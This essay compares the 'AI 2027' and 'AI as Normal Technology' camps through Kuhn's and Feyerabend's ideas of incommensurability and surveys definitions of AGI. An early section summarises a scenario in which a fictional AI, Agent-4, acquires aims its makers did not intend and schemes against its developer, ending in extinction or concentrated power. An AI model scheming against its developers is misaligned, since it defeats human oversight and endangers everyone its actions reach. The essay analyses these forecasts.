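# Incommensurability and shifting meanings of shared terms in debates about the future of AI

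## Who are the two camps, and how do they describe the gap between them?

Incommensurability is the lack of a common measure between two theories. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend brought the word into the philosophy of science in 1962 to describe rival theories whose supporters do not share the meanings of their terms. Something similar seems to happen in the debate about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), where two well-informed groups read each other closely and use much the same vocabulary, but still complain of talking past each other.

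The fast-takeover camp expects AI to automate AI research soon and then to far exceed humans, and sees a serious risk that it will take power. The normal-technology camp expects AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, with people staying in charge. Each camp has a main text, and the two came out twelve days apart in April 2025.

### A scenario and an essay

*AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for the leading AI developers. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the draft in a livelier style. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger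 dkalish traces the idea behind the scenario to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

Recursive self-improvement drives the plot of AI 2027. AI systems improve the design of AI systems, which speeds up further improvement. AI 2027 measures this with the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI help. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 its AI can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply, and the multiplier rises to 4. It reaches 10 by June, when most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful, and 50 by September, when a single copy of the newest system, Agent-4, does better AI research than any human.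 Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December. The multiplier covers only algorithms. AI 2027 counts computing power as the other half of progress and assumes it keeps growing at its old rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI progress as a whole about five times as fast.

The danger comes from how OpenBrain trains these systems. It rewards them for succeeding at hard tasks, but rewards honesty only where the trainers can check the answer. Agent-4 therefore ends up with aims that differ from the ones its makers wrote down, and it schemes against OpenBrain. *AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". According to a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

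*AI 2027* gained a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians were somewhat later. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is improbable. The forecasters are more confident in the scenario up to the end of 2026, where they mostly extended straight lines on graphs of computing power and test scores. Beyond that they had to guess how much AI would speed up its own development, and they thought progress in 2027 might plausibly be five times faster or slower than they wrote.

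The other text is an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, wrote it with Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there. They describe current AI, make predictions about its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

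Their causal story has four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products that people and firms can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, often with changes to the structure of firms, to norms and to laws. Each stage has its own speed limit:

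- In invention, researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect unfashionable ones, as they neglected neural networks for decades.
- In innovation, developers have to test products in the world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop of trial and improvement, but it took more than two decades, because mistakes on a road are dangerous.
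- In adoption, people need time to change how they work and to learn what a tool gets wrong.
- In diffusion, institutions have to change. Factory owners saw little gain from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra split the second of these limits into two parts in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan. Developers must wait for data from real use, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

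The two camps disagree about how fast the laboratories will move, but they disagree more about where the outcome is decided. In *AI 2027*, it is decided in the laboratory, and everyone outside responds too late. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument holds even if progress in methods speeds up without limit, because benefits and risks come mostly from deployment. On their account, even if OpenBrain did a year's research in a month, hospitals and courts would not do a year's adapting in that time.

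Joshua Rothman interviewed Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Kapoor in a single afternoon for his *New Yorker* article "Two Paths for A.I." (2025). He wrote that he could not keep both accounts in his head at once, and he likened the experience to discussing spirituality with Richard Dawkins and the Pope. This is one journalist's impression, but the comparison fits in one respect. A believer and an atheist disagree about whether there is anything to discuss, and Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent.

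### The exchange of 2025

Alexander replied for the fast-takeover camp that summer, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic", Kuhn's term, though he did not develop the allusion. He meant that he and his colleagues expect recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to end in models so capable that calculations about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. He wrote that the strongest answer he could give was his group's entire body of work.

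He still disputed six particular theses, including that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse, that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that people can control AI safely without first giving it the right aims. On diffusion, he thinks the four-stage account fails because the adopters who matter in *AI 2027* are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI, so the slow stages barely apply to them. Once they have superintelligence, they can use it on the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

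The two sides once agreed on a claim without narrowing their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's role in AI research would grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. Alexander accepted this, but replied that continuous change can still be steep, giving exponential curves and the face of Mount Everest as examples.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 with a guide to their own position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They considered Alexander's reply a good-faith effort that "mostly talks past us". They disagreed with him about what the cruxes were. In particular, he treated AI self-improvement as central, but they had thought it hardly worth mentioning. They declined to answer point by point because they thought they would probably talk past him too. They said moderated conversations worked better, having held eight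 to ten in the past year.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to offering a theory of the gap. They write that a worldview consists of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, epistemic tools (ways of finding things out), predictions and possibly values, which reinforce one another and form a tight bundle. For example, the *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they reply that it will look pretty much as it does in 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and considers it a flaw when they offer no concrete scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor think writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other worldview, because they believe human and political choices could lead to very different futures.

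On this picture, a middle position is hard to hold. Many people had tried to place themselves between the two texts, as if these were ends of a scale. But the texts give different causal accounts of how technology affects society, and anyone who mixes them risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge". This argument has some merit. For example, a reader who splits the difference and expects superintelligence around 2045 has picked a date but hasn't said whether outside institutions could hold such a system back, which is the point in dispute. It also follows, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale.

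Another passage in the same guide seems to weaken this claim. It says that the case about the economy and the case about safety rest on largely different arguments, so a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Someone could then take a middle position, believing that businesses will take decades to absorb AI and also that people will struggle to control the most advanced systems. The guide also suggests that readers looking for moderation may find it in the essay itself, since the essay's expectations about AI and jobs are at the aggressive end of what economists expect.

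The second claim concerns obviousness. The core of the normal-technology thesis is that a long causal chain runs from a more capable AI to an effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Many readers find this almost tautological. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they state it anyway because contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. This is a good observation about psychology, but the thesis is not empty, because Alexander denies part of it. According to the guide, many limits on AI lie outside the system and can't be removed by improving its design. Alexander expects a superintelligent system to get past those same limits, so one side is wrong about a matter of fact, even if each finds its own view self-evident.

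Meanwhile, some of the same people were looking for common ground. In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where the participants tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which he, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised until they could all sign it. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

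The statement relies mainly on a definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, and faster and cheaper. Using this definition, both sides agree that AI is broadly a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if anyone develops and deploys it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful. The rest of the statement lists what both sides expect over the next few years and the policies they both support, such as independent audits of AI developers and protection for whistleblowers.

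The six describe their remaining disagreement as one about how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor do not believe a laboratory can produce it by enlarging its models. They expect it to require long interaction with the real world, which would determine the pace of development. The three *AI 2027* authors see current systems as its forerunners and think it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. The joint statement does not resolve this, but it states the disagreement in terms both sides accept, which the exchange of essays had not done.

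### Where the camps stand at the end of 2026

The fast-takeover camp has moved its forecasts later, then earlier again. At publication in April 2025, the median years for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. By the joint statement, they were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had advanced faster than they expected, and moved their forecasts earlier. An update in August changed little.

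The large shift came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues used this estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this roughly as AI that a company would be less willing to lose than all its human researchers.

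Their advice has become firmer along with the forecast. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even in this slower scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, so what one camp calls caution would look like upheaval to the other. By 1 December, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) was calling for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

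*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published on the same day as the November forecast, announced a research organisation, STABL, and restated the normal-technology position with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. Kapoor and colleagues call people who take only AI's power seriously technological determinists. They include many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI down. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously end up defending the status quo. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the quadrant that takes both seriously, and find few others there.

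The attention to self-improvement is new. The 2025 essay gave it little room, whereas STABL intends to measure progress towards it, partly by testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research. The causal story is unchanged, with human and organisational change setting the pace, and so is the preference for resilience, meaning a society able to absorb shocks from AI, over reliance on getting each model's aims right. The chart seems at odds with the earlier warning against mixing worldviews, because its two separate axes let people combine a high estimate of AI's power with a high estimate of the obstacles.

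Many people who think hard about AI belong to neither camp. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which is much too fast for the normal-technology camp. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also wants companies to slow the improvement of their models, but he rejects the pause that Lifland calls for. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that automated AI research may be close and that its effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, set out a sceptic's case against recursive self-improvement. The linguist Emily Bender raises a more basic objection. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, present or near-future.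 If she is right, neither camp's forecast has a definite subject.

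## What did Kuhn and Feyerabend mean by incommensurability?

The word "incommensurability" comes from geometry. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into both. Lengths of 90 cm and 120 cm are commensurable because a 30 cm unit fits three times into one and four times into the other. The side and the diagonal of a square have no such unit. Suppose they did, and the largest one fit q times into the side and p times into the diagonal. Then p and q have no common factor greater than 1, because otherwise a larger unit would fit both. By Pythagoras's theorem, p² = 2q². So p² is even, which makes p even, and p = 2r for some whole number r. Substituting gives q² = 2r², so q is even too. But then p and q share the factor 2, which contradicts the choice of the largest unit.

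No unit measures both the side and the diagonal of a square exactly, but people can still compare the two lengths. The diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side, and anyone can calculate the ratio to more decimal places. Kuhn made this point in 1976, in a passage that Sankey (1993) quotes in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*. Kuhn complained that most readers had taken him to mean that incommensurable theories could not be compared, although the mathematical term does not imply this.

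Others used the metaphor of incommensurability before Kuhn and Feyerabend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck used the German word in 1927 for the gap between medical and scientific thinking, and Einstein wrote in 1949 of weighing "incommensurable qualities" when choosing between theories. Kuhn and Feyerabend were colleagues at Berkeley and read each other's drafts, but they meant slightly different things by the word, and Kuhn changed his mind about it more than once.

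### Kuhn's three changes

As a graduate student in physics in the 1940s, Kuhn read Aristotle on motion and found passages that looked like nonsense. He could not believe that so able a thinker had written them. The text made sense once he stopped taking "motion" to mean only a change of position. Aristotle's word, *kinesis*, also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. Kuhn gave up theoretical physics to pursue what he had found.

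The result was *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), in which Kuhn argued that a mature science spends most of its time in a settled state he called normal science. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, researchers in this state share a paradigm, meaning a body of theory, instruments and values, and in particular a stock of admired solutions on which they model their own. They use the paradigm to solve puzzles and do not try to refute it. If enough stubborn anomalies pile up, they lose confidence in it, and a rival paradigm may take over. Kuhn called the traditions before and after such a revolution incommensurable, for three connected reasons.

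One aspect of incommensurability is that scientists change their minds about which problems a theory has to solve, and so about what counts as a good solution. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected a theory of motion to explain why bodies attract one another. Newton only stated that they do, and many people rejected his theory for that reason. Once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped treating the question as a scientific one, until general relativity answered it. A science can even lose an answer in a revolution. Chemists before Lavoisier could explain why the metals resemble one another, but his theory discouraged chemists from asking the question.

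Concepts change as well. A new paradigm usually keeps much of the old vocabulary but relates the words to each other in new ways. Some laymen scoffed at Einstein because they thought space could not curve. Kuhn thought they were not simply wrong, because in Newton's physics "space" meant something flat and unaffected by matter. Similarly, part of what Copernicus's critics meant by "earth" was a fixed position, so a moving earth sounded mad to them.

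The last change, which Kuhn thought the most fundamental, is in what scientists see. Watching a stone swing on a string, an Aristotelian saw a heavy body falling with difficulty toward its natural resting place. He would have measured its weight, the height to which it had been raised and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo saw a pendulum, a body that came close to repeating the same motion forever, and measured the radius, the angle and the time per swing. The laws of pendulums could almost be read off Galileo's data but could not have been derived from the Aristotelian's. Kuhn wrote that supporters of rival paradigms work in different worlds, "in a sense that I am unable to explicate further". He also wrote that both look at the same world and cannot see whatever they like. He never fully reconciled these statements in the book, and much of its reputation for irrationalism comes from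 readers who remembered only the first.

A dispute between two French chemists involved all three changes. At the end of the eighteenth century, Proust held that substances always combine in fixed proportions by weight, and Berthollet denied it. Each had impressive experiments. Berthollet could point to salt water, in which the proportion of salt varies. Proust replied that salt water is a mixture, not a compound, and so is not a counterexample.

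Kuhn argued that the line between mixture and compound was not a convention chemists could redraw at will, though he admitted it was tempting to say that a definition would settle the dispute. To accept Proust's definition, a chemist had to give up a well-supported theory. Most chemists of the time believed that forces of affinity held all substances together and that the same forces made salt dissolve, so they would have wanted any laboratory test for compounds to include salt water. Air also gave them a good argument, because if oxygen and nitrogen were only mixed, the heavier oxygen should sink to the bottom. Dalton, whose atomic theory vindicated Proust, never satisfactorily explained why it doesn't.

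### Planets and the no-overlap principle

Kuhn spent the next three decades making the idea narrower and more exact. He dropped standards and perception from the definition and kept the part about concepts. The version he arrived at is taxonomic incommensurability, a failure of translation between theories that sort the same things into conflicting kinds. "Planet" is the standard example, because Ptolemy's astronomers and Copernicus's both used the word:

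| Body | For Ptolemy | For Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | planet | planet |
| Sun | planet | star |
| Moon | planet | satellite of the earth |
| Earth | fixed centre, not a planet | planet |

In 1962 Kuhn had already argued that the Copernicans changed the meaning of "planet" rather than merely discovering a fact about the sun. They changed it so that the word would still draw a useful distinction in the heavens as they now understood them. His later work explains why such a change blocks translation.

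The explanation starts with kind terms, which are words such as "gold", "liquid" and "force" for the sorts of thing that scientific laws describe. People learn these words in groups. Nobody can master "liquid" without "solid" and "gas", because learning the word means learning to tell the three apart. Physics students learn "force" together with "mass" and "weight", by working through problems that apply Newton's laws and Hooke's law of springs. A kind term therefore comes with expectations about how things of that kind behave.

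Kuhn added the no-overlap principle, under which two kinds in the same vocabulary may share members only if one kind contains the other. Dogs and mammals can overlap because all dogs are mammals, but no dog is also a cat and no gold is also silver. Anything that belonged to two such separate kinds would fall under two sets of laws, and people would have conflicting expectations about it.

Suppose a follower of Ptolemy adds the Copernican "planet" to his vocabulary as an extra term. Mars belongs to both kinds, the sun only to the old one, and the earth only to the new one, so the kinds overlap and neither contains the other. He would also have to expect Mars to circle both the earth, as Ptolemaic planets do, and the sun, as Copernican planets do. If he keeps only his old meaning, the sentence "planets orbit the sun" is incoherent, because the sun is one of the planets. According to the Stanford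 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn concluded that he has to replace his concepts because he cannot supplement them.

The no-overlap principle fills a gap in Kuhn's writing from around 1970, when he sometimes argued as if a change in a word's meaning were enough for incommensurability. Sankey objects that it isn't. If two groups swapped the meanings of "left" and "right", a translator would only need to swap them back. Translators can also use a phrase where the other language has a single word. Translation really fails only if one theory lacks the means even to define a term of the other. Conflicting kinds could cause this, because a phrase that picks out the right objects would still leave out the old classification that gave the term its meaning.

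Kuhn also insisted in 1983 that the failure is local. Most words that two theories share mean the same in both, and only a small group of terms, defined in terms of one another, causes trouble. His example was phlogiston, the substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies give off. A modern chemist can often say in modern words what "phlogiston" refers to in a particular old text. But the old explanations of the word use "principle" and "element" in senses that modern chemistry also lacks, so a reader has to learn all three together. Kuhn said he had always meant the idea in this local form, though Sankey finds that far from obvious in Kuhn's 1962 book.

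Kuhn recommended that a reader faced with such a group of terms learn them as a second language. He had once described a historian of science as a kind of translator, but later withdrew this. The historian learns to use the old terms as their first users did, the way a child learns a first language, and then keeps the old and new vocabularies separate. A bilingual person can understand both theories and explain where they diverge without being able to translate every sentence of one into the other. Some critics, including Donald Davidson, have asked whether an untranslatable language makes sense at all. Others have argued that theories remain comparable whenever their terms refer to the same things.

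### The same values, weighed differently

Kuhn later removed standards from his definition of incommensurability, but philosophers still discuss his early remarks about them. They call the idea methodological incommensurability, the lack of shared standards that would settle which theory is better. In 1962 Kuhn wrote that in the choice of a paradigm "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". This sounded as if scientists settled their disputes by something like a vote.

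Kuhn later took a milder position, which Sankey sets out in *Incommensurability and Theory Change*. Scientists of all schools share a list of values: a theory should be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. But these values are not rules that lead everyone to the same choice. People may apply the same value differently, taking "simple" to mean either easy to use or free of complexity. They may also agree on what the values mean but weigh them differently when one theory is more accurate and its rival is simpler.

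Astronomy in the decades after Copernicus shows how this can happen. His theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, so accuracy was no reason to switch. It also conflicted with the rest of physics, because it undid the accepted account of why things on earth move as they do and put nothing in its place. But some astronomers found it neater. Astronomers could reasonably choose either theory, depending on whether they cared more about elegance or about fit with the known physics. The case for Copernicus became stronger when Kepler, working from his theory, published tables of planetary positions that were far more accurate than any computed from Ptolemy's.

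This claim is more modest and more plausible than the one from 1962. It allows people to disagree rationally for a time without implying that every choice is equally good. It is also separate from the problem of translation. Two astronomers could mean the same thing by every word and still weigh accuracy and simplicity differently. They could also agree on those weights but classify celestial objects in conflicting ways. Sankey notes that some philosophers expect taxonomic and methodological incommensurability always to occur together in real revolutions, but the arguments for the first concern meaning, while those for the second concern what justifies a belief.

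### Feyerabend's disjoint theories

Feyerabend came to the term "incommensurability" through a dispute about logic. Many philosophers of science in the 1950s held that a good new theory explains its predecessor by entailing it. On this view, physicists should be able to deduce the old laws of heat from the theory of molecules. In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend replied that such deductions fail in the most important cases because the same words mean different things in the premises and the conclusion.

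Temperature was one of his examples. Classical thermodynamics, which describes heat without reference to molecules, defines temperature by means of an ideal reversible engine running between a hot level and a cold one. The ratio of the two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat the engine takes in at the hot level to the heat it gives up at the cold level:

T₁ : T₂ = Q₁ : Q₂

If the engine takes in 400 joules and gives up 300, the ratio of the temperatures is 4 to 3. Physicists also assumed that this ratio is unique and does not depend on what the engine is made of. Feyerabend pointed out that the definition and this assumption together imply the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics, which allows no exceptions. So anyone who uses "temperature" in the classical sense has already accepted the strict law.

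In the kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules, and occasionally, by chance, some of it flows from a colder body to a hotter one. The strict second law of thermodynamics is therefore false, and no quantity in the kinetic theory behaves exactly like classical temperature. A physicist can call the average energy of the molecules "temperature", and the numbers will agree closely in ordinary cases, but this gives the word a new meaning. Feyerabend made the same argument about mass, which is a property of the body alone in Newton's physics but a relation between the body and a frame of reference in relativity, even though the measured values match at low speeds.

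Feyerabend called two concepts incommensurable when nobody can define one in terms of the other or connect them by a true empirical statement. When the main concepts of two theories are incommensurable, the theories are deductively disjoint. No one can deduce either theory from the other, and no prediction from one can formally agree with or contradict a prediction from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the sentence "The ball fell down". An Aristotelian who says this means that the ball went towards its natural place, while a Newtonian means that gravity pulled it towards the earth's centre of mass. On Feyerabend's account, the Newtonian's prediction that the ball will fall doesn't contradict the Aristotelian's prediction that it will not, although the two sentences look contradictory.

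He accepted that people can move between theories. A physicist may use classical concepts one day and relativistic ones the next, but not both in the same argument, because the combined premises would be inconsistent.

Feyerabend's view goes much further than Kuhn's later view. For Kuhn, only a few connected terms change meaning, so astronomers could easily compare Ptolemy's and Copernicus's predictions of where Mars would appear. For Feyerabend, the change of meaning spreads to every statement that follows from the theory, including reports of observations. He therefore restricted the idea to universal theories, those that bear on everything there is. This excludes Kuhn's favourite example, Ptolemy and Copernicus, because they wrote only about the heavens.

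If no sentence of one theory contradicts any sentence of the other, it is hard to see what makes them rivals. Feyerabend's wording does not settle this, because at the end of his essay he says that the best new theory is both inconsistent and incommensurable with its predecessor, and on the next page he treats these as alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he means that such theories conflict over what exists. If the kinetic theory is true, nothing in nature has a temperature in the classical sense, so the classical theory describes nothing. On this reading, the two theories cannot both be true, even though neither formally denies what the other asserts.

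### The test case of Brownian motion

Feyerabend had a method for testing such rival theories against each other. His example, taken from the physicist David Bohm, was Brownian motion, the constant, irregular jiggling of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. Scientists had known about it for decades before anyone used it as evidence against the second law of thermodynamics.

The strict second law rules out a perpetual motion machine of the second kind, which draws heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turns it into work with no other effect. A Brownian particle is such a machine, because it keeps moving against the resistance of the liquid using energy from the liquid's own heat. This motion is visible under any good microscope, and it shows that the strict law is false.

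Feyerabend asked whether someone who had only classical thermodynamics could have found this out. They would have needed to follow the particle's exact path to work out the changes in its energy of motion and the energy it spent pushing through the liquid. They would also have needed to measure the temperature and heat flow in the surrounding liquid precisely enough to show that the liquid lost as much heat as the particle gained in energy. No experiment could do this. They could instead have waited for a fluctuation large enough to measure, but these are very rare and nobody could repeat one on demand, so other scientists would have suspected a mistake.

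Physicists refuted the law in another way. Einstein used the kinetic theory, in which molecules strike the particle from all sides and the blows do not quite cancel out, to calculate statistics of the resulting motion, such as how far a particle should wander on average in a given time. Jean Perrin then confirmed the calculation by measuring real particles. The kinetic theory had made a precise new prediction, and classical thermodynamics could not explain the result. The familiar jiggling counted as evidence against the strict second law only after this confirmation.

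Feyerabend argued that some facts that refute a theory can be recognised only by people who have a rival theory to interpret them with, so testing one theory at a time against the facts can miss them. If scientists accepted new theories only when these agreed with established ones, they would keep whichever theory came first and protect it from the tests most likely to refute it. He therefore wanted scientists to develop several conflicting theories at once, including incommensurable ones, even while the established theory seemed to be doing well.

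The example supports this lesson well, because the obstacles to a direct test were real. It is weaker support for the claim that theories can be completely disjoint. Perrin's results could count against classical thermodynamics only if its supporters accepted his reports of where the particles went, and nothing in the example suggests that they understood those reports differently than he did.

### Comparing without a common measure

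Kuhn and Feyerabend both repeatedly denied that incommensurable theories are incomparable. Kuhn wrote in 1962 that it makes "a great deal of sense" to ask which of two competing theories fits the facts better. He noted that few chemists took more than a decade to decide that Lavoisier's theory fitted better than Priestley's. He denied only that anyone could settle the matter by translating both theories into a neutral language and comparing them sentence by sentence.

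Some of the comparisons Kuhn described are close to Feyerabend's test. When Fresnel proposed that light is a wave, his opponent Poisson worked out that the theory implied a white spot at the center of a round disk's shadow, which he thought absurd. Fresnel then showed that the spot exists, and French resistance to the wave theory quickly collapsed. To derive this consequence, Poisson only had to understand the theory well enough to reason within it, not accept it. Kuhn later compared this skill to speaking a second language.

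To explain predictive success without relying on shared meanings, Feyerabend imagined a robot with no senses, only a theory and a description of the starting conditions. He compared it with people who do not know the theory but have learned by observation to find their way around the same surroundings. If the robot reacts just as they do, the theory predicts well. Judges can apply this test to two incommensurable theories in turn, because they compare only behaviour and need not match the meanings of words. Feyerabend admitted that the test is partly subjective, because it treats the trained observers as the standard even though their own beliefs affect how they react. He thought that no more objective test was possible.

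Kuhn and Feyerabend did think that incommensurability undermined the idea of progress towards the truth. They argued that if each revolution changes the kinds of thing that scientists take to exist, nobody can say that each successive theory is closer to the truth than the one before. Kuhn still believed that science progresses, in the sense that later theories solve more puzzles.

### How each man widened the idea

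In his last years Kuhn came to see incommensurability as a gap between specialties that exist at the same time, as well as between earlier and later theories. He compared scientific revolutions with the formation of new species. A field may split into specialties, each with its own training, and specialists in different branches may use the same words to sort the same objects into conflicting kinds. They then have the same trouble understanding each other that a historian has with an old text. Kuhn thought this barrier was useful because it keeps the new specialties apart, as reproductive isolation keeps species apart. The definition of incommensurability did not change. An outsider can still look for overlapping kinds in the vocabularies of two living specialties, and can also question the specialists.

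In *Against Method* (1975), Feyerabend extended incommensurability to whole worldviews. His main case was the change from Homer's Greece to the first Greek philosophers, who, as he described it, replaced a world that was an aggregate of parts with a world of underlying substances. He also began to write of incommensurable perceptions, attitudes and frameworks of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now held that incommensurability is hard to define explicitly and that one can only show it. This wider notion covers far more human disagreement than his 1962 one, but it is much harder to check. Feyerabend could state the two definitions of temperature and point to the law on which they conflict, but he had nothing so exact for Homer.

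## What does each camp mean by "AGI"?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention a collection of over twenty definitions of AGI. People who argue about when AGI will arrive often have different definitions in mind. The two camps also have a more basic disagreement about whether AGI would be a property of a machine at all.

### The main definitions

Early users of the term meant different things by it. *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) quotes an early definition that required AGI to rival the human brain in complexity and to be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel made the term popular among computer scientists in 2001. Legg, now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg* that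 he means a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can do. His definition does not mention the brain.

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 describes AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR cites a December 2024 report that Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial definition of AGI. It also cites a remark by Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, that true AGI would mean 10 per cent economic growth.

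For several years, a good deal of money depended on the term "AGI". According to natlikethat's blog post *Why there is no AGI*, the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI allowed OpenAI's board to declare that the company had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. In April 2026, the companies replaced this clause with a fixed date in 2032.

Other researchers define AGI by cognitive ability rather than economic output. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI. The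 tests are adapted from those psychologists use on people.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
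| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, the ability to retain new information such as the gist of a story or a correction from a user. The abilities are weighted equally, and different weights would change the totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that although psychologists developed the theory independently of AI, Hendrycks and colleagues decided how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and set the pass mark. Still, the list is much more specific than earlier definitions. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, contrasts it with the 2023 paper's vaguer requirement that an AGI handle "a wide range" of tasks.

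Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. They do not measure specialised professional know-how, and they warn that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. A system could therefore score 100 and still fall well short of OpenAI's definition.

Demis Hassabis, who founded the company that became Google DeepMind, has a more demanding idea of AGI. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 must work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Nearly every well-educated adult would fail this test. Today's leading models cannot take it, because their training data includes Einstein's work.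 Somebody would have to train a new model on old texts alone, so the test would assess a method of building AI more than any product.

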